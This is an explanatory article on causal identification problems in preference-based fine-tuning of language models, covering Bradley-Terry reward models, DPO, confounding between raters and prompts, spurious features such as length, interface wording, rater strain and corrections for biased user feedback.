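# Causal confounding and spurious correlations in preference-based fine-tuning

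## How preference fine-tuning works and what its data would have to satisfy

Preference-based fine-tuning comes late in the training of a language model, after the model has learned to continue text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers that people wrote. Developers collect preference data, in which each record contains a prompt, two responses, and a rater's choice between them. They then use these records to train the model to produce more responses of the kind that raters prefer. In the original method the raters are people, but another model can take their place.

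Preference fine-tuning infers what is good from what people choose, and that inference can be weak. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on several language models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", which was out of date. GPT-4 correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, which was also many times longer and much more cautious. We cannot tell from this record which of these differences moved the rater, or whether the caution made the answer any better.

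Statisticians call a quantity identified if they could compute it from unlimited data of the kind collected, together with stated assumptions. If a quantity is not identified, collecting more of the same data will not fix the problem. So before asking how well a model has learned from preferences, we have to ask which quantities the preference data identify.

### From choices to a trained model

The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then sample pairs of responses from that model, show them to raters, and use the raters' choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives a response to a prompt a single numerical score. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts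 the language model, now called the policy (a rule for producing responses), so that its responses score well. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to judge between two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers also rarely stop after one pass. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes production systems in which the preference data and the reward model are repeatedly updated.

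Getting from choices to numbers takes a model of how raters choose. The usual one dates from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. It gives every response y to a prompt x a hidden reward r(x,y), and sets the probability that a rater prefers y to another response y′ at

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards make the choice a coin toss. A lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. To train the reward model, developers look for the r that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over the data of

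−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)),

where y_w is the response the rater preferred and y_l the one the rater passed over. If r is a weighted sum of attributes, Liu and colleagues point out, this is logistic regression on the differences between the two responses. The familiar weakness of regression comes with it: when two attributes always rise and fall together, the fit has no way to divide the credit between them.

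The formula also depends only on differences in reward. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt doesn't change the predicted choices, so the data can rank two bad answers without showing that both are bad. A single choice doesn't show how strongly the rater felt, either. Strength can be estimated only from how often raters choose one response over the other, so a slight preference that nearly everyone shares looks the same as a large gap in reward.

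In the reinforcement learning phase, developers maximise the average reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and a reference model, normally the model they started from. The divergence measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from. This problem has an exact solution on paper:

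π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them exponentially towards high reward.

Rafailov and colleagues turned this solution round. Solved for the reward, it reads r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains goes straight into the Bradley–Terry formula and gives the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

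−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Minimising this loss trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

DPO is simpler to run than RLHF with a separate reward model, and the two methods can differ in how well they use limited data. But DPO has the same identification problem, because it is still maximum likelihood estimation under the Bradley–Terry model, with the reward expressed in terms of the policy. If the effects of length and correctness cannot be separated when a reward model is trained on a set of choices, they cannot be separated by running DPO on those choices either.

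Fine-tuning now combines people's comparisons with preferences supplied by models and rewards computed by a program, for instance by checking a maths answer or running software tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, reserves learned reward models for tasks that no program can check, such as open-ended helpfulness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions workers on data platforms who help through "preference selection", and the company's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning.

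### The choices nobody recorded

In causal inference, each patient in a drug trial has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without, and we observe only one of them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) apply this idea to preference data in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. The treatment is everything the rater sees, which is a prompt x and responses y and y′, and the outcome is the rater's choice. Each rater has a potential choice L(x; y, y′) for every possible triple, equal to 1 if the rater would choose y and 0 if the rater would choose y′. For example, the person who compared the two answers about South Africa would also have made some choice between GPT-4's answer and the bare words "Cyril Ramaphosa", but the data don't include that choice because nobody offered the pair. A reward model has to predict such unrecorded choices because the policy will soon produce responses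 that no rater has seen.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give three assumptions that together bridge the gap. The first is consistency, which means that the recorded choice is the rater's potential choice for the triple they saw. This is mostly a matter of definition, but it may not hold if the rater's choice for the same triple also depends on something the notation leaves out, such as the pairs they judged just before.

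The data must also be free of unobserved confounders, which influence both which responses are compared and how the rater judges them. Suppose medical experts and lay people each write their own questions and rate the replies. The experts ask about niche topics, receive replies full of jargon, and like jargon. Technical replies will often win in such data, but only because the people who saw them were those who like them. Formally, the potential choices must be statistically independent of the triple (X, Y, Y′) that the rater received. This condition concerns who rates the texts, regardless of what the texts contain. A developer can satisfy it by assigning prompts to raters at random, but may well violate it by recording users' judgments of replies to their own questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulate this violation with raters who want help and raters who probe for harm.

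If the developer knows the relevant fact about each rater, there is a remedy, which is to compare experts with experts and lay people with lay people. It works only if each group has seen every kind of triple. That is the conditional form of the last assumption, overlap, also called positivity. In its plain form it requires every triple to have some chance of turning up, and none to be certain:

0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′) < 1 for all x, y and y′.

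Under these assumptions Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove their Proposition 1:

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′].

The left side is the share of all raters who would pick y over y′ if everyone saw that triple, and the right side is the share who did pick y among those who saw it. The two are equal because overlap guarantees that some raters saw the triple and independence makes them representative of the rest, so the average potential choice is the same in both groups. By consistency, the recorded choices of the raters who saw the triple are their potential choices. If the Bradley–Terry model also holds, applying the inverse of σ to the share gives the difference in reward. For example, if 88% of raters pick y, its reward is about 2 higher than that of y′.

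Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the assumptions sufficient but not strictly necessary. When one assumption fails, data from several different environments can sometimes still identify an effect. A dataset that breaks an assumption therefore no longer guarantees identification, but this doesn't prove that nothing can be learned from it.

### Why raw text defeats overlap

No preference dataset comes close to satisfying overlap in its plain form. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, and overlap requires every pair of them on every prompt. A language model that samples its words gives almost any string some tiny probability, so the condition arguably holds in the limit of infinite data, but that limit has no practical relevance. In real datasets, a triple of a prompt and two responses often appears only once,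 judged by one rater, and nearly all possible triples never appear.

The way out is to assume that most of the text does not matter. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suppose that a function compresses each prompt and response into a set of latent attributes, and that the rater's reward depends on these alone. Some belong to the prompt, such as its topic or the type of task. Others belong to the response, such as factual correctness, style or length. The prompt's attributes have to stay in because they change what the others are worth: the right degree of brevity for a summary is wrong for a short story. Overlap then needs to hold only for combinations of attributes. Write z_x for the attributes of the prompt and z and z′ for those of the two responses. Proposition 2 says that

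E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | z_x, z, z′].

The average choice raters would make on an unrated pair of responses equals their average choice on rated pairs with the same attributes. For example, nobody needs to have rated the bare answer "Cyril Ramaphosa" if raters have seen enough other correct, terse and unhedged answers to simple factual questions.

This assumption helps only if the list of attributes is complete and every combination of them occurs in the data. If the list omits courtesy, the effect of courtesy on people's choices will be credited to the attributes that correlate with it, an error known as omitted-variable bias. Language models don't write every combination, since complete answers tend to be long and questions about work tend to draw a formal tone. Each attribute added for completeness makes overlap harder to achieve, and twenty yes-or-no attributes already allow about a million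 kinds of response and a trillion kinds of pair. Developers also aren't given the list. A reward model has to learn its own attributes from the text, and it may learn one that merely correlates with what the raters cared about.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much limited overlap harms a reward model, using UltraFeedback, a dataset of feedback from AI models. Each response had one score for truthfulness and another for following instructions. Instead of asking people to choose between responses, they picked the winner of each pair with a formula that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction following a weight of three quarters. They built training sets in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees, hid the scores from the reward model, and tested it on pairs where the correlation was negative.

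| Correlation in training data | Accuracy on similar new pairs | Accuracy where the correlation is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy in the right-hand column falls from 64.5% to 57.8% on the same kind of test, while a developer who checked only on data similar to the training set would have seen a loss of less than two points. The gap between the right-hand and middle columns probably exaggerates the damage, because pairs in which one score is high and the other low have closer total rewards and are harder for any model to judge. The correlation across the whole of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is close to ordinary conditions. None of these training sets violates overlap outright. With unlimited data the reward model could have separated the two attributes, but informative pairs are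 rare in these finite samples, which causes the loss.

### What randomly assigned pairs leave open

Imagine a developer who removes confounding altogether. A representative pool of raters receives prompts and pairs of responses at random, and nobody rates replies to a question of their own. Whether the resulting data "identify" what the developer wants depends on which of these questions the developer has in mind:

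- How does the rater's choice change if one whole response replaces another?
- How does the rater's choice change if one attribute of a response changes and the rest stay fixed?
- How does the true worth of the response change under that same edit, whatever the rater thinks?

With random assignment, the experiment can measure how whole responses affect raters' choices. For each pair, the share of raters who picked y estimates the share who would pick it if everyone in the pool saw the pair. Because that share is an average, it can hide groups who want opposite things. Liu and colleagues treat this as a problem of deciding whether to estimate average, subgroup or individual utility. Whichever group the developer picks, the experiment measures the effect of these responses on that group's choices if it includes enough of its members and records who they are.

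Randomly assigning responses to raters is not enough to identify the effect of a single attribute on choice, because the language model determines which attributes occur together when it generates the text. Suppose a model produces only two kinds of response, long and complete or short and incomplete, and raters pick the long, complete one 80% of the time. A reward of 1.39 for completeness and nothing for length fits this perfectly, since σ(1.39) is 0.80. So does a reward of 1.39 for length and nothing for completeness, and so does any way of splitting 1.39 between them. All these reward models have the same loss, however many comparisons are collected. Their predictions differ for a pair that the data never contained, a short, complete response against a long, incomplete one. The model that rewards only completeness predicts that 80% of raters will choose the short response, while the model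 that rewards only length predicts 20%.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt the average marginal component effect to measure the effect of an attribute. The measure is how often raters prefer a response with the attribute to one that lacks it but is otherwise the same, averaged over the possible settings of all other attributes. A result of 50% means no effect on average, as long as raters do not favour one side of the screen. The analyst chooses the weights for the average, and the choice matters when an attribute helps on some prompts and hurts on others. Estimating the measure requires data in which the attribute varies separately from the attributes that usually accompany it. One source of such data is the counterfactual rewrite, a copy of a response edited to change one attribute and keep the rest. Length is hard to change this way because it is difficult to add words without adding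 content.

Suppose the rewrites succeed, and raters pick the longer of two otherwise matching responses 60% of the time. Length then has a causal effect on choice, because changing the length changes the choices. The extra words might make the response easier to follow, or they might not help readers at all, with hurried raters taking length as a sign of care. Either explanation could account for the 60% rate, and neither more raters nor more careful randomisation would distinguish them. To tell them apart, the developer needs evidence other than choices, such as a fact check or a test of what readers understood. Without it, the developer has to assume that raters choose what is good.

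That assumption may not hold for rating done as paid work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can shift what annotators notice, tolerate and reward. The paper presents this as a plausible and testable source of distortion, and does not claim to have shown how large it is. A randomised experiment would not remove the distortion, because it would still be accurately measuring the choices of tired people.

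A spurious feature is an attribute that predicts preference in the training data but does not affect quality, even if it sways raters. Length is spurious if the extra words help no one. A causal feature is an attribute that affects true quality. Earlier work had less need to consider whether spurious features sway raters. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied simulated robots and separated features that influence the true reward from nuisance features that only correlate with them. Their preference labels came from a predefined reward formula, so the simulated rater never preferred a worse outcome because of a nuisance feature. Human raters can, and the terms become less clear. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar define the reward as what the individual rater assigns and count length among the attributes that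 may shape it, but they also give length as an example of a spurious feature. Both descriptions can be right, because length can influence a rater's choice without affecting quality. Whether they are can depend on the prompt, since a page-long answer is worse for someone who asked for a one-line summary.

Spurious features and confounders need different remedies. Confounders arise from how raters are matched with responses, so random assignment removes them. Spurious features remain after random assignment because they are part of the text.

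A mild preference for a spurious feature can have a large effect on the trained model, because the formula for the best policy contains an exponential. A 60% preference for the longer response corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41. If two responses differ only in length and the reference model would produce them equally often, the best policy produces the longer one 1.5 times as often as the shorter when β is 1, and about 58 times as often when β is 0.1.

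## When the people who rate also write the prompts

Suppose that experts and lay users type their own prompts into a chatbot and then choose between two replies, one detailed and one plain. Experts write 90% of the niche prompts and 10% of the everyday ones, and lay users write the rest. Experts choose the detailed reply 80% of the time and lay users 30% of the time, whatever the prompt. The detailed reply wins 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of the comparisons on niche prompts and 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35% on everyday ones. A reward model that fits these choices will score the detailed reply 1.10 higher than the plain one on niche prompts and 0.62 lower on everyday ones, although the type of prompt affects nobody's choice. If the developer had assigned the prompts at random to equal numbers of experts and lay users, the detailed reply would have won 55% of the time on both types of prompt.

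Both calculations average the same choice rates, but with different weights. Write x for the type of prompt, c for the kind of rater, and L = 1 when the rater chooses the detailed reply. Then:

- share in the data = Σ_c P(c | x) · E[L | x, c]
- share under random assignment = Σ_c P(c) · E[L | x, c]

In the data, each group's choices count in proportion to how many prompts of that type the group wrote, whereas under random assignment they would count in proportion to the group's size. A developer who recorded which raters were experts can recover the 55% from the confounded data by weighting each group by its size. About a hundred of every thousand niche prompts come from lay users, so the lay users' choices on those prompts must together count as much as the experts' choices on the other nine hundred. If experts had written every niche prompt, overlap would fail and there would be no lay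 choices to reweight.

Whether the 75% does harm depends on who uses the finished model. If its users resemble the raters, someone with a niche question is probably an expert, and 75% is a good prediction of what that person wants. The prediction can become wrong when the link between person and prompt changes. For example, a hospital might put the model into an app for patients, who ask niche questions about their own illnesses. The reward model would still score the detailed reply well above the plain one, though 70% of these patients would choose the plain one.

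### Two standards in one dataset

In HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, the people who rated the replies also wrote the prompts. In one half of the data, raters mostly asked ordinary questions or requested help, and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other half, they mostly tried to elicit harmful behaviour, and judged which reply was less harmful. Because the judging standard changes with the type of prompt, the data don't include choices based on helpfulness alone for prompts written to elicit harm.

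Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, ran into this when they trained one reward model on both halves. The model learned to recognise the kind of prompt, and scored replies to harmful prompts by harmlessness and replies to ordinary prompts by helpfulness. A developer might be happy with that, but the three wanted to study raters whose standard cannot be guessed from the prompt. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite standard, with instructions based on those Anthropic had given its raters. When GPT-3.5 judged by the same standard as the human rater, the two agreed 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with their raters.

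Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these added labels to control the amount of confounding. Each comparison has a prompt type (from the helpful or harmless half of the dataset) and an objective by which the rater judged it, and ρ is the probability that the two match. At ρ = 0.5 the prompt type is unrelated to the objective, and at ρ = 1.0 they always match, as in the original dataset. They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, with ρ from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 and half of the comparisons judged by each objective. They then tested reward models on new comparisons, both matched and mismatched. The mismatched comparisons test cases absent from the original data, such as a helpfulness rater choosing between responses to a harmful prompt.

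They compared three reward models, all of which start from the same fixed numerical summary of the text, computed by the language model Llama-3-8B:

- The base model is a single network that takes the rater's objective as one more input.
- The multihead model first computes a representation of the text without using the objective, then passes it to one of two smaller networks, one for each objective. The idea is that the attributes of a text don't depend on who is judging it.
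- The adversarial model adds a further network to the multihead design, which tries to guess the objective from the representation.

The training problem for the adversarial model is

min over θ, w · max over φ of [ L_R(θ, w) − λ · L_adv(θ, φ) ].

L_R is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, L_adv is the error of the guessing network, and λ, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set to 1, balances the two. Training adjusts φ to make the guesses more accurate, while adjusting θ, which produces the representation, to make them less accurate and keep the Bradley–Terry loss low. When ρ is high, the objective nearly determines the prompt type, so a representation that is useless for guessing the objective should also contain little information about the prompt type. They use the objective as a proxy because real datasets would not come with labels for prompt type.

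The table gives accuracy for four of the six values of ρ.

| ρ | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

At ρ = 1.0, all three models score below 55% on mismatched comparisons, where chance is 50%, and the adversarial model does slightly worse than the base model. The training set has no mismatched examples for a more sophisticated architecture to learn from. At ρ = 0.9 it has about 3,000, which raise the adversarial model's accuracy by 5.4 points but the base model's by only one. The mismatched examples and the adversarial design therefore help much more together than either does alone. A developer who tested only on matched comparisons would miss all of this,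 because accuracy there rises slightly as the confounding gets worse.

The results are harder to interpret because people labelled the matched comparisons and GPT-3.5 labelled the mismatched ones. Lowering ρ weakens the link between prompt and objective, but it also adds GPT-3.5's labels to the training set. GPT-3.5 also labelled the mismatched test comparisons, so some of the improvement may come from learning its labelling patterns. Comparing the three models at the same ρ is safer because they all learn from the same labels.

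The adversarial term also carries a risk, because it penalises any feature that predicts the objective, whether or not quality depends on it. One such feature is how dangerous a request is, which can affect which reply is better.

In the study, every comparison comes with the rater's objective, and all three reward models use it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that most developers lack this information. A chatbot's log of choices would not normally include it, and without it the developer can neither reweight the groups nor tell which head of the multihead model to train. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters for their reasons, or inferring objectives from raters' background and past conversations, but they did not test either idea. When users can also decide whether to give feedback, selection is a further problem.

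### Disagreement without confounding

In the opening example, randomly assigning the prompts doesn't remove the disagreement between experts and lay users. The 55% is a correct average, but it describes neither group. Who wrote which prompts matters only because the two groups have different tastes, and the developer still has to decide whose preferences the model should follow.

A standard reward model makes that decision without anyone having chosen how. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the standard they were applying. They prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule. The Borda count of a response is its average probability of winning against the available responses:

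BC(a) = (1/|A|) · Σ_b P(a preferred to b),

where A is the set of responses and a response counts as half a win against itself. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, the same mix of hidden contexts for every pair, and a reward model free to give each response any score.

The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit. Leaving aside a small penalty on large scores, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss requires that, for every response a,

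Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b).

The fitted scores must reproduce each response's total rate of wins. The predicted rate grows with r(a), so the response with more wins gets the higher score.

Here is a small example from their proofs. Response A is worth 10 to 60% of raters and nothing to the other 40%. Response B is worth 3 to 90% of raters and 1 to the remaining 10%, who are among those that get nothing from A. Response C is worth 2 to everyone. Each rater picks whichever response is worth more to them, so A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. The Borda counts are

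- A: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57
- B: (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60
- C: (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.33

The reward model ranks B first, even though A has the highest average value (6, against 2.8 for B) and a majority prefers A to each of the others. B ranks first because it beats C so reliably. Without C, A would have ranked first. The learned ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the developer collected.

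Comparisons alone don't contain enough information to recover average value, whatever algorithm is used. Suppose a new response is worth 3 more than the old one to half of the raters and 1 less to the other half, for an average gain of 1. Now suppose it is worth 1 more to half and 3 less to the other half, for an average loss of 1. Raters split evenly in both cases, so the developer can't tell which case holds, however many comparisons they collect. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which the Borda ranking agrees with the ranking by average value. Roughly, raters' deviations from the average must be independent and follow the same distribution for every response. That is plausible for careless mistakes, but much less so for a response that matters enormously to a minority. Their example is a college-admissions assistant whose mostly well-off customers would rather not read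 about grants for low-income students.

As a partial remedy, they trained the reward model to output a spread of scores for each reply. A reply that does well by one standard and badly by another gets a wide spread, and the developer can rank replies by a pessimistic score, taken from near the bottom of each spread. They tested this on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the partly relabelled HH-RLHF data scored the harmful reply above the safe one in 25.1% of pairs. Pessimistic scoring with their best version cut that share to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. They scored existing replies and did not train a chatbot with these rewards.

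This method doesn't need a record of who used which standard, but it does need both standards to appear on similar prompts. In the original HH-RLHF data they rarely do, so a reward model's training data would contain little conflict on any one kind of prompt. The Borda theorem has a similar limit, because it assumes the same mix of raters for every pair. When people write their own prompts, that mix varies with the kind of prompt. In the opening example, experts gave nine in ten of the ratings on niche prompts.

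### What the screen asks for

Raters can also take their standard from what the interface shows them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, ran experiments in which people compared routes in a delivery game on a grid. The experiments did not involve a language model. Participants first learned that most moves subtract a point, coins add a point, reaching the destination adds 50, and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. They then chose between two routes at a time, each usually three moves long.

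There are at least two sensible ways to choose between routes. One is to count the points collected along each route. The other is to judge the decisions by how much the route gives up compared with the best possible play. The two rules disagree when, for example, one route picks up a coin while the other heads straight for the destination. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to push people towards one rule or the other, each with a control group that got no push. The table shows the share of choices that followed the intended rule, first in the control group and then in the group that got the push.

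| What they changed | Towards points collected | Towards good decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Showed the relevant numbers on screen | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Trained people to use the rule | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Changed only the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In the last experiment, the control group saw the question "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead shifted choices by about ten points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect, perhaps because most people were already judging that way. The training experiment also changed the final question to name the quantity used in the rule, so its result combines the effects of the training and the new wording.

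The game was scored the same way for every group, so differences in quality can't explain these changes in choice. Some participants applied a rule they had doubts about. Participants trained to prefer the path with more points so far were asked how often they agreed with that rule, and they averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Those trained to judge by decisions averaged 6.3 for their own rule.

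The ten-point effect of wording comes from groups of only nine participants each, after the researchers excluded 33 of 60 people for poor comprehension or inattention. The significance tests also treat every choice as independent, although each person made about fifty. The percentages shouldn't be applied to chatbots either, because most language-model fine-tuning treats a whole reply as a single step, where the difference between the two rules largely disappears. But the view of a preference as something like a survey answer, which depends partly on the question, does apply to chatbots. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as an opportunity to design interfaces that make raters behave as the learning algorithm assumes. They also point to earlier findings that annotators sometimes override their own judgement when they think their answers will train a system.

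If every rater sees the same screen for every comparison, the wording of the question affects what the developer is measuring but isn't a confounder. It becomes one when it varies with the kind of prompt. Suppose one contractor handles coding prompts and asks which reply is more useful, while another handles medical prompts and asks which is safer. A difference between the two sets of choices could come from the prompts or from the questions. HH-RLHF has this problem too, because its two halves came with different instructions. A developer can avoid it by randomising the wording within each kind of prompt and recording which version each rater saw.

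### Strain and fatigue

The rater's state of mind is harder to record than the wording of a question. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes a way to look for its effects, along with a simple model of how they would enter the data. Let p₀ be the probability that a rater in an ordinary state prefers one response to another. Strain changes this probability by δ, and a fraction f of the judgements come from strained raters. The share in the data is then

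p = p₀ + f · δ.

Moods that push raters in different directions average out. But if strain keeps pushing them the same way, collecting more judgements does not remove the shift f · δ. With illustrative values of f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, which raises the difference in reward by 0.12. With β = 0.1, this multiplies the best policy's odds of producing the favoured response by about 3.3.

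Shared working conditions also make raters' judgements resemble one another, so a dataset contains less independent information than its size suggests. In the proposal's model, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, give an effective sample of about 48. The correlation doesn't alter the average shift in this model, but it makes the shift harder to estimate. Checking whether raters agree would not reveal the bias, because raters under the same strain may still agree.

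Whether a rater's strain confounds the data depends on where it comes from. Suppose a rater spends the morning on prompts about abuse and self-harm, and the strain changes how they judge similar prompts in the afternoon. The schedule has tied the rater's state to the kind of prompt, which makes that state a confounder. Shuffling the prompts across raters and shifts would break that tie, though it would not relieve the strain. The prompt being judged may also upset the rater, who then picks the warmer reply. In that case the strain is part of how the prompt affects the choice, so adjusting for the rater's mood would remove some of the effect the developer wanted to measure.

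Nobody has measured any such effect in preference data for language models. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and it is unclear how often people who compare chatbot replies work under similar conditions. If the proposal is right, strained raters will increasingly favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation as their exposure to distressing material grows. Testing this directly requires records of what each rater saw and when, which only companies hold. Outsiders could check whether finished models are unusually validating on prompts about distress, but a company might have trained for that warmth on purpose.

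## Clicks and upvotes from ordinary users

Few chatbot users compare two replies for the developer, but many copy a passage or press a thumbs-up button. These signals are inexpensive to collect, and OpenAI has used thumbs-up data to train ChatGPT. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls training reward models on clicks, copies and upvotes "observational reward modeling". *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) presents a different method, also called CausalRM, that splits a reward model's internal representation into causal and non-causal parts.

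A click applies to a single reply, so the reward model learns to predict whether a user likes that reply, not which of two replies the user prefers. In principle, clicks can show that two replies are both bad, which comparisons can't.

Wang, Pan and colleagues see two problems with user feedback. It can misstate what the user thought, for instance when someone presses the wrong button. Users also respond mostly when they feel strongly, so the replies that get feedback differ from those the reward model will later score. Their method, CausalRM, addresses the first problem with a modified loss and the second by weighting the records.

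### Users who stay silent

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 replies, and users like 600 and dislike 400. If 20% of the pleased users and 50% of the displeased users leave feedback, the developer's log contains 120 likes and 200 dislikes, an approval rate of 37.5% instead of 60%.

The standard correction is inverse-propensity weighting, which weights each record by one divided by its propensity, the chance that it appears in the log. A like counts as 1/0.2 = 5 pleased users and a dislike as 1/0.5 = 2 displeased users, which restores the original 600 pleased and 400 displeased users.

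This works because we know the 20% and the 50%. In this example the chance of leaving feedback depends on the opinion itself, and a real log doesn't contain the opinions of people who stayed silent. The developer sees 120 likes, 200 dislikes and 680 silences, and every row of this table would produce that log:

| Replies that users liked | Feedback rate, pleased users | Feedback rate, displeased users |
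|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60% | 25% |
| 375 | 32% | 32% |
| 600 | 20% | 50% |
| 800 | 15% | 100% |

The log is therefore consistent with any true approval rate from 12%, if every silent user was displeased, to 80%, if all of them were pleased.

Developers usually estimate propensities with a model that predicts from the prompt, the reply and the user's history whether the user will give feedback. This is enough if, among cases with the same inputs, the chance of feedback doesn't depend on what the user thinks of the reply. If all 1,000 replies in the example have the same inputs, the model estimates a propensity of 32% for each. Every record then gets the same weight, so the weighted estimate stays at 37.5%.

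To do better, the developer needs information from outside the log, which could come from surveying a random sample of the silent users. About 71% of them would say they were pleased (480 of 680). Adding 71% of the 680 silent users to the 120 recorded likes gives an estimate of about 600 pleased users. This works only if pleased and displeased users are equally likely to answer the survey. Otherwise the developer has to make an assumption about how users' opinions affect whether they respond, and it may be impossible to check that assumption from the log alone.

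### Feedback that misstates the opinion

Recommender systems have both problems too, because people choose which films to rate and sometimes rate them carelessly. *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which shares authors with CausalRM, corrects for both at once by combining a modified loss with weighting.

Let a be the share of pleased users whose feedback appears as a dislike, and b the share of displeased users whose feedback appears as a like. Write ℓ₁ for the reward model's loss if the user liked the reply and ℓ₀ for its loss if the user did not. The corrected losses are

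- for a recorded like: [(1 − b) · ℓ₁ − a · ℓ₀] / (1 − a − b)
- for a recorded dislike: [(1 − a) · ℓ₀ − b · ℓ₁] / (1 − a − b)

As long as a + b is below 1, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true opinion when averaged over the possible errors. Suppose everyone leaves feedback, 10% of pleased users are recorded as dislikes (a), and 20% of displeased users are recorded as likes (b). With 600 pleased and 400 displeased users, the log contains 540 + 80 = 620 likes and 380 dislikes. The corrected loss counts each recorded like as 8/7 of a true like and each recorded dislike as −2/7 of one, which gives 620 × 8/7 − 380 × 2/7 = 600 true likes, the actual number of pleased users.

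Combining this with the weights gives the full estimator,

(1/N) · Σᵢ oᵢ · ℓ̃ᵢ / p̂ᵢ,

where N is the number of replies, oᵢ is 1 if reply i received feedback and 0 if not, ℓ̃ᵢ is the corrected loss and p̂ᵢ is the estimated propensity.

The error rates also have to be estimated. To do this, Li and colleagues assume that at least one case in the data is certain to be a true like and at least one is certain to be a true dislike. The highest probability of a recorded like in the data is then 1 − a, and the lowest is b. Their method also requires the error rates to be the same for every case.

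In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) think uniform label error rates are unrealistic for chatbots. Raters rarely disagree about a reply that ignores an explicit instruction, but often disagree when two replies are both reasonable. If error rates vary from case to case, noisy labels alone generally can't identify them, so Pan and colleagues add a small set of clean labels.

One experiment tested a correction for label errors on existing datasets, keeping 5% of the training labels clean and flipping some of the rest by a formula. On HelpSteer, whose scores come from human annotators, an uncorrected reward model had an R² of −0.19, which is worse than predicting the average label every time. The full correction raised it to 0.34, while a version that assumed the same error rate for all cases reached 0.10.

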